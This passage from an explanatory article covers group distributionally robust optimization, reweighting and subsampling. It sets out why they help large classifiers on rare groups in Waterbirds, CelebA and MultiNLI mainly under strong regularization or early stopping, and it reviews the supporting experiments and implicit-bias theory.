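# Strong regularization and early stopping as preconditions for group-robust training

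## What is group-robust training, and what does it mean to fit the data perfectly?

Group-robust training is a family of machine-learning methods that aim to raise a classifier's accuracy on the part of its data where it does worst. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, to one of a fixed set of labels. Classifiers are ordinarily trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that increases as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Because ERM weights every example equally, a small and unusual part of the data has little effect on the result, and a model can do very well on average while often failing on that part.

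The best-known remedy, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), minimizes the loss on the group with the highest loss instead of the average loss over all the data. In experiments since 2019, it has helped large neural networks much less, and sometimes not at all, unless a heavy penalty on the parameters or stopping training early kept the model from fitting its training data perfectly.

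### Groups and the two kinds of accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, an artificial image dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto scenes of ocean, lake or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background usually matches the label but does not determine it. An input feature like this is called a spurious attribute.

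Each combination of label and spurious attribute forms a group, and Waterbirds has four. Its 4,795 training images consist of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A model that gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong and everything else right still has a training accuracy of 98.8%. A model that uses only the background would be right on 4,555 images, for an average accuracy of 95%, but its accuracy in two of the four groups would be zero.

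Worst-group accuracy exposes both failures. It is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each group, and for both of these models it is 0%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes it as a guide to how a model would perform if the test data were heavily skewed towards its most difficult group.

Two other datasets recur in this literature. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Its spurious attribute is the presence of *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing* in the second sentence. The crowdworkers who wrote the pairs tended to use these words when writing contradictions. About three quarters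 of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, according to the group counts in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 1.2% |
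| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | entailed, neutral or contradictory | negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailed pairs with a negation word | 0.7% |

By the same arithmetic as for Waterbirds, a model could fail on every blond man in CelebA, or on every entailed pair with a negation word in MultiNLI, and lose less than one point of training accuracy. All three datasets are still in use. *Whitening* reports results on each, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses Waterbirds and CelebA.

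For Waterbirds, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues compute average test accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, because the test set has a different mix of groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 training images, and a test set in the same proportions would have too few of these images to measure accuracy reliably. They therefore split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so waterbirds on land make up 11% of the test images.

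A model's average error depends heavily on how its groups are weighted. In slides presenting their work, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues give a standard model's error rates as 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. Weighted by training shares, the average error is 2.7%, which the slides round to 3%. For the same model, the error rate over the balanced test set would be about 13%, and the plain mean of the four groups about 17%. Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, observe that large groups dominate the weighted average, and they report the plain mean beside it.

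CelebA and MultiNLI do not have this problem because their test sets have roughly the same group mixture as their training sets. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) marks Waterbirds as the only one of its four benchmarks with a shift between splits. However, keeping the training mixture leaves fewer test examples from rare groups, which makes worst-group accuracy less precise. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so a single photograph can change worst-group accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

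### The group DRO objective and its algorithm

Write L_g(θ) for the average training loss on group g when the model has parameters θ, and p_g for that group's share of the training examples. ERM solves

minimize over θ: Σ_g p_g L_g(θ)

which is the ordinary average, sorted by group. Group DRO solves

minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

The maximum can also be written as a weighted sum, Σ_g q_g L_g(θ), in which an opponent picks non-negative weights q_g that add up to 1 to make the sum as large as possible. A weighted average never exceeds its largest member, so the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The training is called robust because each choice of weights is a possible test distribution, a different mixture of the same groups, and the objective is to find a model that performs well even on the worst mixture. Training requires the group of every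 example, but prediction does not, because the model never receives the group as an input.

Sagawa and colleagues proposed an algorithm that alternates between updating one weight per group and updating the model's parameters. In each round, it multiplies a group's weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size, so the weight grows exponentially with the group's loss. It then divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1, and takes a gradient step on the parameters with each group's loss multiplied by its new weight.

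Suppose two groups each have weight 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 1. Multiplying gives 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.2 ≈ 1.66. Dividing by their sum, 2.27, gives new weights of about 0.27 and 0.73, so the next gradient step counts the high-loss group 2.7 times as heavily as the other. If the losses did not change, one more round would give 0.12 and 0.88. Real step sizes are far smaller. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) tried 0.001 and 0.0001 in *CTC-DRO*, which adapts the method to multilingual speech recognition. At 0.001, with the same constant losses, the shift from equal weights to 0.27 and 0.73 would take a thousand rounds.

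This version updates every weight in each round. The published online algorithm, as Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) restate it in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, draws one group uniformly at random, draws an example from that group, and raises only that group's weight before renormalizing. With the numbers above, drawing the high-loss group gives weights of 0.23 and 0.77. Drawing the low-loss group gives 0.55 and 0.45, which wrongly shifts weight toward the low-loss group. Over many rounds, weight still shifts toward the high-loss group, because the algorithm draws each group about equally often and the high-loss group gains more per draw.

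One could instead train only on the group with the highest loss, and Phan and colleagues write the group DRO update in this simplified form. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues avoided this because an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each step was unstable in some of their trials, and they credit the gradual weights with fixing the instability. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training. They also proved that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Soma and colleagues later improved the dependence on the number of groups and showed that, up to a constant, no algorithm can do better. Both results assume a convex loss, meaning one with no separate valleys, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

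Group DRO weights groups by their loss, which is an imperfect measure of accuracy. In speech recognition, the standard loss grows with the length of the recording. Bartelds and colleagues found that group DRO gave a large weight to Spanish, which had long recordings, even though Spanish was among the languages their models handled best.

### Reweighting and subsampling

Reweighting, a simpler alternative, multiplies each example's loss by 1/p_g so that every group counts equally in the total. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Drawing examples from each group with equal probability has the same effect on average, and Sagawa, Koh and colleagues sampled this way. The weights stay fixed during training, so a harder group still has a higher loss, whereas group DRO keeps shifting weight towards whichever group has the higher loss.

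For convex losses, some fixed weighting always gives the same solution as group DRO, though finding that weighting requires solving the group DRO problem. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues give a toy problem with two data points in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Subsampling balances the groups by randomly discarding examples from the larger ones until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 of 4,795 images for Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 for CelebA, under 5% of the data in each case. Despite this loss, *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) treats subsampling as a serious option, for reasons that depend on what large models do with the remaining examples.

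### Weight decay and early stopping

A neural network is overparameterized when it has enough capacity to fit all of its training examples. Here, regularization means anything that keeps it from doing so.

An ℓ2 penalty adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fixed fraction at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, explain when the two are equivalent. The gradient of the penalty (λ′/2)‖θ‖² is λ′θ, so in a plain gradient step with learning rate α, the penalty subtracts αλ′θ from the parameters, which is weight decay at a rate of αλ′. The two differ under Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Adam also divides the penalty's gradient, so parameters with a history of large gradients shrink less than they would under weight decay.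 AdamW, the variant that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed, applies the decay as a separate step.

*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that even momentum, which adds a fraction of past updates to each new one, breaks the strict equality between an ℓ2 penalty and weight decay. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues trained their image models with an ℓ2 penalty and momentum, and their language model with AdamW. A coefficient from one setting therefore does not transfer to the other, even if both are called weight decay.

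Early stopping means ending training before the training loss has converged, usually when accuracy on held-out data is highest or after a small fixed number of epochs (passes through the training set). It requires no extra term in the loss.

Either method limits the fit only indirectly. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, point out that an overparameterized network's training loss can still approach zero under a weak penalty, and that no penalty strength corresponds to a known level of loss.

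### Fitted labels and vanishing loss

A model can fit its training data perfectly in two senses. It has 100% training accuracy when its most probable label is correct for every training example, and vanishing training loss when it also gives each correct label a probability close to 1.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With two labels, a probability of 0.6 is enough for a correct answer and gives a loss of 0.51. The loss falls to 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 and to 0.0001 at 0.9999, but accuracy is the same in all three cases. Because the loss would reach zero only at a probability of exactly 1, training keeps reducing it by raising the model's confidence, long after the model classifies every training example correctly.

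Ishida and colleagues built a method on this gap. Their *flooding* replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b, where b is a small positive number. Training proceeds as usual until the loss falls below b, when the gradient changes sign and pushes the loss back up. If b is not too large, the model can still fit every label, and the loss hovers around b for as long as training lasts. Training can therefore deliberately keep a network in a state where it fits every label without its loss approaching zero, rather than only pass through that state.

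The two states are very different for group DRO. Suppose the model classifies two groups perfectly, with average losses of 0.01 and 0.4. The worked update above then moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.40 and 0.60, so the method still gives the worse group more weight even though the model makes no training errors. With losses of 0.0001 and 0.0004, the weights stay at 0.50 and 0.50 to three decimal places.

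Papers in this area do not always distinguish zero training error from vanishing training loss. Sagawa and colleagues define overparameterization in 2020 by zero training error, while the 2019 paper on group DRO bases its argument on vanishing training loss. Interpolation, the common term for a perfect fit, is used loosely for either, but in the strict sense it also requires the loss to be at or near zero. Neither guarantees anything about performance on new data. The generalization gap, which is the difference between performance on training data and on new data, can be small for landbirds on land and large for waterbirds on land in the same model, so one has to measure it for each group.

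## What did the experiments behind the claim find?

The first evidence came from a study of a simpler technique than group DRO. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) examined importance weighting, the general form of reweighting, which weights training examples so that the data represent a different mixture. They weighted by class instead of by group, and asked whether the weights still mattered once a network could fit every training example.

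### Class weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton's main experiment used cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images of each animal. They trained 17 versions of a convolutional network, a standard design for images, that differed only in their class weights. One version weighted both classes equally. In the others, the loss on one class counted for a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/256 as much as the loss on the other. They trained each version for 1,000 epochs from nine random initializations, then recorded what share of the test images each network classified as dogs. If the weights had their intended effect, a network that gave dogs 256 times the weight of cats would classify many more images as dogs than one that weighted them equally.

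The weights had this effect early in training, but it shrank over later epochs. After 1,000 epochs, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relation between the weights and the share of images classified as dogs. This was true of the cat and dog test images, test images from the other eight classes, and random noise.

The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label to a test image, after a majority vote over the nine initializations. Agreement was 78% among networks with the same weighting but different initializations. The vote removes some random variation, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that changing the weighting altered predictions no more than changing the initialization did.

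The effect of the importance weights faded slowly. The shares began to converge long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy, so a network could fit every label and still respond to the importance weights. Byrd and Lipton saw the same delay when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. Users typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that the model classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Someone who trained for the usual number of epochs would have stopped while the weights still had an effect.

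Byrd and Lipton then tested which kinds of regularization preserve the effect. An ℓ2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 restored part of it. Dropout, which sets a random half of the hidden units to zero at each training step, did not, though practitioners often treat the two as interchangeable. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to the ℓ2 penalty preventing the very large parameters that training otherwise produces on perfectly fitted data, whereas dropout does not penalize large parameters.

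A residual network, a deeper design with shortcut connections between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs when it had batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers during training. Without batch normalization, it behaved like the ordinary convolutional network. Byrd and Lipton could not explain the difference, since the networks with batch normalization still had large parameters in their final layer.

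Two further experiments tested how general the result is. Flipping the labels of 5% of the training images, so that no rule could truly separate the classes, did not bring the effect back, because the network could still fit the flipped labels. Discarding examples from one class made the network assign more images to the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not rebalance the predictions.

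For practitioners, this means that the influence of the weights depends on the strength of the penalty or the length of training, and neither has an obvious connection to the mixture of examples that the weights are meant to represent. Byrd and Lipton asked whether there was a principled way to choose either setting, but did not offer one. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the fading. Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, returned to the same experimental framework because they thought the question was still not understood well enough.

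Byrd and Lipton kept their importance weights fixed and mostly measured how often a network predicted each class, which is a weak indicator of accuracy on a rare group. Their results did not show whether weights that change with the loss, as in group DRO, would work better.

### How the group DRO experiment worked

Before 2019, researchers had mostly applied distributionally robust training to small convex models or generative models. These models cannot fit their training data perfectly, so their worst-group error was about the same on training and test data. In a paper presented at ICLR 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO, a form of distributionally robust training, on large classifiers that can fit their training data perfectly.

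The experiments used pretrained models: ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT for MultiNLI. On each dataset, they compared a model trained with ERM to one trained with group DRO under the same settings, including a learning rate tuned for ERM. Further experiments repeated the comparison with a much stronger ℓ2 penalty and with a much shorter training run.

| Dataset | Setting | ℓ2 coefficient | Learning rate | Epochs |
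|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 300 |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty | 1.0 | 0.00001 | not stated |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| CelebA | standard | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 50 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 0.1 | 0.00001 | not stated |
| CelebA | early stopping | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 0 | 0.00002, falling linearly | 20 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 0 | 0.00002, falling linearly | 3 |

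The standard settings already regularized ResNet50 with batch normalization and its usual small ℓ2 penalty, and BERT with dropout. Both models still fit their training data.

Early stopping departs from normal practice for the image classifiers but not for BERT. Image classifiers usually train until they converge, so stopping after one epoch is a drastic cut. On Waterbirds, with a batch size of 128, one epoch is about 38 gradient steps. BERT is ordinarily trained for three epochs, so the 20-epoch run is the unusual one. It was added to show what happens at convergence, after a check that it gave equally high average test accuracy.

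Group DRO also samples the groups equally, while ERM goes through the dataset as it is. The sample commands in the code that Sagawa and colleagues released turn on this balanced sampling for group DRO. If both methods make the same number of draws per epoch, group DRO on Waterbirds shows the model each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 21 times per epoch, while ERM shows it once. A comparison between ERM and group DRO therefore measures the combined effect of balanced sampling and loss-based weights.

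### Worst-group accuracy in training and testing

The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent, for each model that Sagawa and colleagues reported in their main comparison.

| Setting | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
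| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, every model fits at least 99% of each training group, and group DRO does not meaningfully outperform ERM on CelebA or MultiNLI. On CelebA, the two methods' results are identical. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so each result has a standard error of nearly four points, and the comparison could miss a modest difference between the methods but not a large one.

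Group DRO does far better than ERM with either form of strong regularization. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rises from 41.1% to 86.7% with the strong penalty and to 88.3% when training stops after one epoch. On MultiNLI, it rises from 66.4% to 77.7% when training stops after three epochs instead of 20. The early-stopped version is still a standard baseline, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes it as the most competitive variant of group DRO.

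The CelebA result also held when the groups were imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. This gave group DRO 64 groups instead of four. With the strong penalty, its accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, below the 86.7% it reached with the correct groups but about twice ERM's 37.8%.

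The abstract reports a benefit of 10 to 40 percentage points from regularized group DRO, but the gain depends heavily on the baseline. In the table, the gain over ERM with the same regularization ranges from 12 points on MultiNLI to 79 points on Waterbirds with early stopping. The gain over ERM with standard settings ranges from 12 to 47 points. The abstract's range is closest to the results of a separate comparison, with each method tuned over a grid of settings.

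### The gain on Waterbirds without strong regularization

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% under standard settings, even though the models trained with and without it both had 100% training accuracy in every group. The paper's statement that group DRO brought no improvement under standard settings, and the usual summary that it fails unless regularization prevents a perfect fit, are fair descriptions only of the CelebA and MultiNLI results.

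The 17-point gain is too large to be due to the chance selection of test images. With 642 test images of waterbirds on land, the standard error of each figure is about two points. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the table gives one number per model and no spread over repeated runs.

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds came without any extra regularization. Switching from standard ERM to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. Adding a strong penalty to group DRO raised it by another 8 points, while adding early stopping instead raised it by 9, for a total gain of 26 with early stopping. On CelebA, switching methods added nothing, and regularization added more than 45 points. The evidence that group DRO needs strong regularization therefore comes mainly from CelebA and MultiNLI, while Waterbirds shows only that regularization helps.

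Sagawa and colleagues do not explain the difference. Batch normalization may contribute, since Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights still affected networks with it after 1,000 epochs. But it cannot be sufficient, because ResNet50 also has batch normalization on CelebA, where group DRO gained nothing. The amount of training may also matter, since the CelebA models took about 64,000 gradient steps and the Waterbirds models about 11,000, which may have preserved more of the weights' early effect on Waterbirds. The learning rates and datasets also differed, so the experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

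It also doesn't show which part of group DRO produced the 17-point gain, because the main comparison has no model that used balanced sampling alone under standard settings. The gain could have come from seeing rare images more often, from the loss-based weights, or from both.

### The penalty that did not help BERT

The ℓ2 penalty worked only for the image models. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven coefficients from 0.01 to 10, and each gave worst-group accuracy similar to or worse than BERT with no penalty. They therefore reported no strong-penalty result for MultiNLI, and the gain on that dataset comes entirely from early stopping.

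A narrow search does not seem to be the reason, since it covered weight decay coefficients from 0.01 to 10. AdamW usually applies decay at a rate equal to the learning rate times the coefficient. Over three epochs, with the learning rate falling from 0.00002 to zero and no opposing gradient, a coefficient of 0.01 would shrink a pretrained parameter by about 0.2%, and a coefficient of 10 would shrink it by about 85%.

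Part of the problem may be that a penalty can erase what the model learned in pretraining, although the experiment did not test this. According to *Elastic Representation* (2025), magnified weight decay can also undermine BERT's performance. Stronger weight decay does not hurt every language model, however. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), which uses a variant of group DRO on the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the validation loss of all nine groups.

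In the usual summary, "strong regularization" refers to both early stopping and a strong penalty. Early stopping helped group DRO on all three datasets, while the strong penalty helped on two.

### Strong regularization made ordinary training worse

Without group DRO, regularization hurt the rare groups in both image tasks. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty cut ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, and early stopping cut it to 6.7%. On CelebA, the strong penalty lowered it from 41.1% to 37.8%, and early stopping to 25.0%. On MultiNLI, early stopping had almost no effect on ERM.

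With the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land in training, and in the single-epoch run only 4. A network that cannot fit every training example must misclassify some, and under ERM the errors fall on the rare groups because those groups barely affect the average. The Waterbirds model with 21.3% worst-group accuracy still had an average test accuracy of 95.7%.

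Much of the gap between the two methods in the regularized rows therefore comes from ERM getting worse. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the strong penalty beats ERM with the same penalty by 63 points, but it beats group DRO under standard settings by only 8. Someone who adds a strong penalty to ordinary training to protect a rare group could easily make the problem worse.

### Generalization gap or training error

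Sagawa and colleagues read these results as evidence that poor worst-group accuracy in a fully fitted network comes from the generalization gap and not from training error. In a talk on the work, they said that "group DRO only controls training error", which is already close to zero in a fully fitted network. In their view, regularization narrows the gap between training and test performance but adds some training error, and group DRO then keeps that error low in the worst group.

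The strong-penalty runs fit this account well. The table below restates their results as error rates and adds the difference between worst-group test and training error.

| Dataset | Model | Training error | Test error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM, standard | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Waterbirds | ERM, strong penalty | 64.3 | 78.7 | 14.4 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO, strong penalty | 2.5 | 15.4 | 12.9 |
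| CelebA | ERM, standard | 0.1 | 58.9 | 58.8 |
| CelebA | ERM, strong penalty | 59.6 | 62.2 | 2.6 |
| CelebA | Group DRO, strong penalty | 6.6 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

The penalty greatly reduces the difference under both methods. The methods differ instead in worst-group training error, which is above 59% for ERM and below 7% for group DRO.

The worst group in training may not be the worst group in testing. Sagawa and colleagues report that for the Waterbirds model with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group, waterbirds on land, fell by 15.4 points between training and testing, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Since no group had a test accuracy below 84.6%, the smallest group must have had a training accuracy of 100%. Even with a penalty 10,000 times the default, the network classified all 56 training images in that group correctly, and its training errors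 were in other groups. The penalty therefore prevented a perfect fit to the dataset as a whole, but not to the smallest group. Its benefit for that group must have come from a change in how the network fitted those images or from a higher remaining loss on them, and accuracy figures alone don't show which.

The early-stopping runs are weaker evidence about the generalization gap. In the image tasks, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was higher on test data than on training data, by 12 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. This is probably because training accuracy was averaged over the whole epoch, including the first steps, when the network had learned very little, while test accuracy was measured on the finished model. If so, the difference is not a generalization gap. The test accuracies still show that early stopping works, but not that it works by narrowing the gap.

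The strong-penalty runs are also confounded by a change in learning rate. The penalty interacts with batch normalization, so each penalty strength needed its own learning rate, and the runs used the highest one that kept training stable. On Waterbirds, the penalty coefficient rose by a factor of 10,000 and the learning rate fell by a factor of 100. If that run also lasted 300 epochs, its learning rates add up to the same total as three epochs at the standard rate. The penalized model may therefore have succeeded partly because it stayed closer to its pretrained parameters, which is also an effect of early stopping.

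Later evidence suggests that the learning rate does matter. In *Rank2Replace*, Feng, Liao and Lin (2026) trained a small classifier on fixed image features and varied the learning rate and weight decay. At a learning rate of 0.0001, raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2%. At 0.001, the same change lowered it from 58.3% to 49.3%. Their classifier is far smaller than ResNet50, so the numbers do not carry over, but weight decay can help at one learning rate and hurt at another.

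A different kind of test supports the other half of this interpretation, that group DRO has no signal to learn from once the loss is very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) applied group DRO to classifiers that had already finished training and relied on a spurious attribute. Their training loss was often minimal from the start, and the resulting updates to the model were negligible. Because group DRO started from a biased model and not from general pretrained parameters, it could not influence the early part of training, when Byrd and Lipton found that importance weights have their largest effect.

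## Why does the robust objective lose its effect once every training example is fitted?

A loss cannot be negative, so a model with zero average training loss has zero loss on every example, and therefore on the worst group. Such a model minimizes both the ERM and group DRO objectives. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, credit a 2014 paper by Wen, Yu and Greiner with an earlier version of this argument.

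Cross-entropy never reaches zero, but the argument still holds approximately. The average loss is Σ_g p_g L_g, where p_g is group g's share of the data and L_g is its loss. No term is negative, so L_g is at most the average loss divided by p_g. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 of 4,795 images, so its loss is at most 86 times the average. If the average loss is 0.0001, this group's loss is at most 0.0086, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% on the correct label and leaves group DRO almost nothing to reduce.

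But this does not show that group DRO and ERM produce the same model. An overparameterized network can fit its training data in many ways, and some of the resulting models classify new photographs of waterbirds on land much better than others. All of these models minimize both objectives equally well. The model that a training run reaches depends on its starting point and on the path of gradient descent, and group DRO's weights do change that path. A full explanation has to show that the weights don't change where the path ends. Theorists study this as implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one particular solution when many fit equally well.

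### Squared loss: only one solution within reach

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analysed the class of methods that train on a weighted sum of the examples' losses, including methods whose weights change from step to step. This class includes ERM, reweighting and group DRO. In group DRO, each example's weight is its group's current weight divided by the size of the group.

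Their first theorem concerns a linear model, which predicts θ·x, the sum of the input features multiplied by the parameters. The model has more parameters than there are training examples, and its loss on example i is half the squared difference between θ·x_i and the target y_i. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σ_i q_i(t) (θ(t)·x_i − y_i) x_i

where q_i(t) is the weight of example i at step t. The change in the parameters is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number. The weights affect those numbers, but they cannot introduce a direction that is not already a combination of the inputs. However the weights vary, the total change since the start of training therefore stays in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all their combinations.

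If the n inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, their span has n dimensions. Fitting all n examples exactly imposes n equations, which have exactly one solution in the span. From a given starting point, gradient descent can therefore reach only one model that fits every example, and any weighting that brings the training loss to zero leads to that model.

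Suppose the training data are the input (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and the input (0, 1, 1) with target −1. Every parameter vector of the form (1 − s, −1 − s, s) fits both examples, for any number s. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only reach vectors of the form (a, b, a + b), of which only (1, −1, 0) fits both examples. Giving the second example ten times the weight makes b move faster at first, but gradient descent still ends at (1, −1, 0).

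The theorem assumes that the training loss reaches zero. In a second theorem, Zhai and colleagues proved that it does if the learning rate is small enough and every example's weight settles at a positive value. In their proof, when the weights are fixed, the guaranteed rate of progress is proportional to the smallest weight. Giving an example zero weight would remove the guarantee, because it amounts to deleting the example.

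In group DRO, the group weights plausibly converge to positive values. Before normalization, each weight is the exponential of the step size times the group's accumulated past losses. If the losses shrink by a constant factor at each step, their sum is finite, so the weights level off and none falls to zero after normalization.

To check the theory, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on six MNIST images of handwritten digits, five showing a 0 and one showing a 1. Whether they used ERM, reweighting or group DRO, the training loss went to zero and the parameters converged to the same vector. The group DRO weights settled at positive values, as the second theorem requires. The experiment confirms the theory in the setting it describes, but six images and a linear model give little evidence of how a large network would behave on new data.

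According to *Contextures* (2025), the squared-loss result also holds for gradient descent with momentum and for Adam, if the training loss converges to zero. The argument easily covers momentum, since a sum of past updates stays in the span of the inputs. But Adam rescales each parameter's update separately, which can take the updates out of the span, so at least the simple version of the proof does not apply to it.

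### Logistic loss: convergence to the max-margin classifier

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which for two labels is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m is the model's score multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The loss is positive for every finite margin, so no finite parameters minimize it on data that the model can separate. The parameters instead grow without limit during training, and a linear model's predictions depend only on their direction.

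*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a linear boundary can separate the two labels, gradient descent converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Once the margins are large, each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m), where m is its margin. An example with a margin of 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 20, so the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors, end up controlling the direction.

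At large margins, multiplying an example's loss by a weight q has the same effect as lowering its margin by log q. If a waterbird on land counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land, it behaves like an unweighted example with a margin 4.1 lower. This adjustment stays fixed while the margins grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps of gradient descent, the parameters equal the max-margin solution times log t, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. Fixed weights change only the remainder, which matters less as log t grows.

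Wang and colleagues give a simpler explanation for whole-number weights. Weighting an example by 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies do not change which boundary lies farthest from the nearest example.

Xu and colleagues proved the general result for fixed positive weights on separable data. They bounded the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction by a term that depends on the weights, divided by log t. The weights can therefore affect how fast the direction converges, and the best weights are concentrated on the support vectors, but the limit is the max-margin direction whichever weights are used.

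### A one-dimensional example

Suppose there is a single feature, x. Every majority example has x = +2 and the label +1, and every minority example has x = −1 and the label −1. The model's score is wx + b, and its boundary is where the score is zero. The max-margin boundary is the midpoint between the two values, 0.5.

Soudry and colleagues note that if the intercept b is an ordinary parameter, gradient descent minimizes w² + b² subject to every margin being at least 1, whereas the standard max-margin problem minimizes w² alone. The two problems can give different boundaries. Here the constraints are 2w + b ≥ 1 and w − b ≥ 1, and both problems have the solution w = 2/3 and b = −1/3, which puts the boundary at 0.5. The calculation doesn't involve the weights, so the limit is the same for any positive weights.

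But the boundary takes an extremely long time to get there. Suppose there are 99 majority examples and one minority example. Under ERM, the majority has 99% of the weight, while reweighting gives each group half. The table shows where the boundary would be late in training with a learning rate of 0.1. The calculation uses the exponential loss e^(−m), which is almost identical to the logistic loss at large margins.

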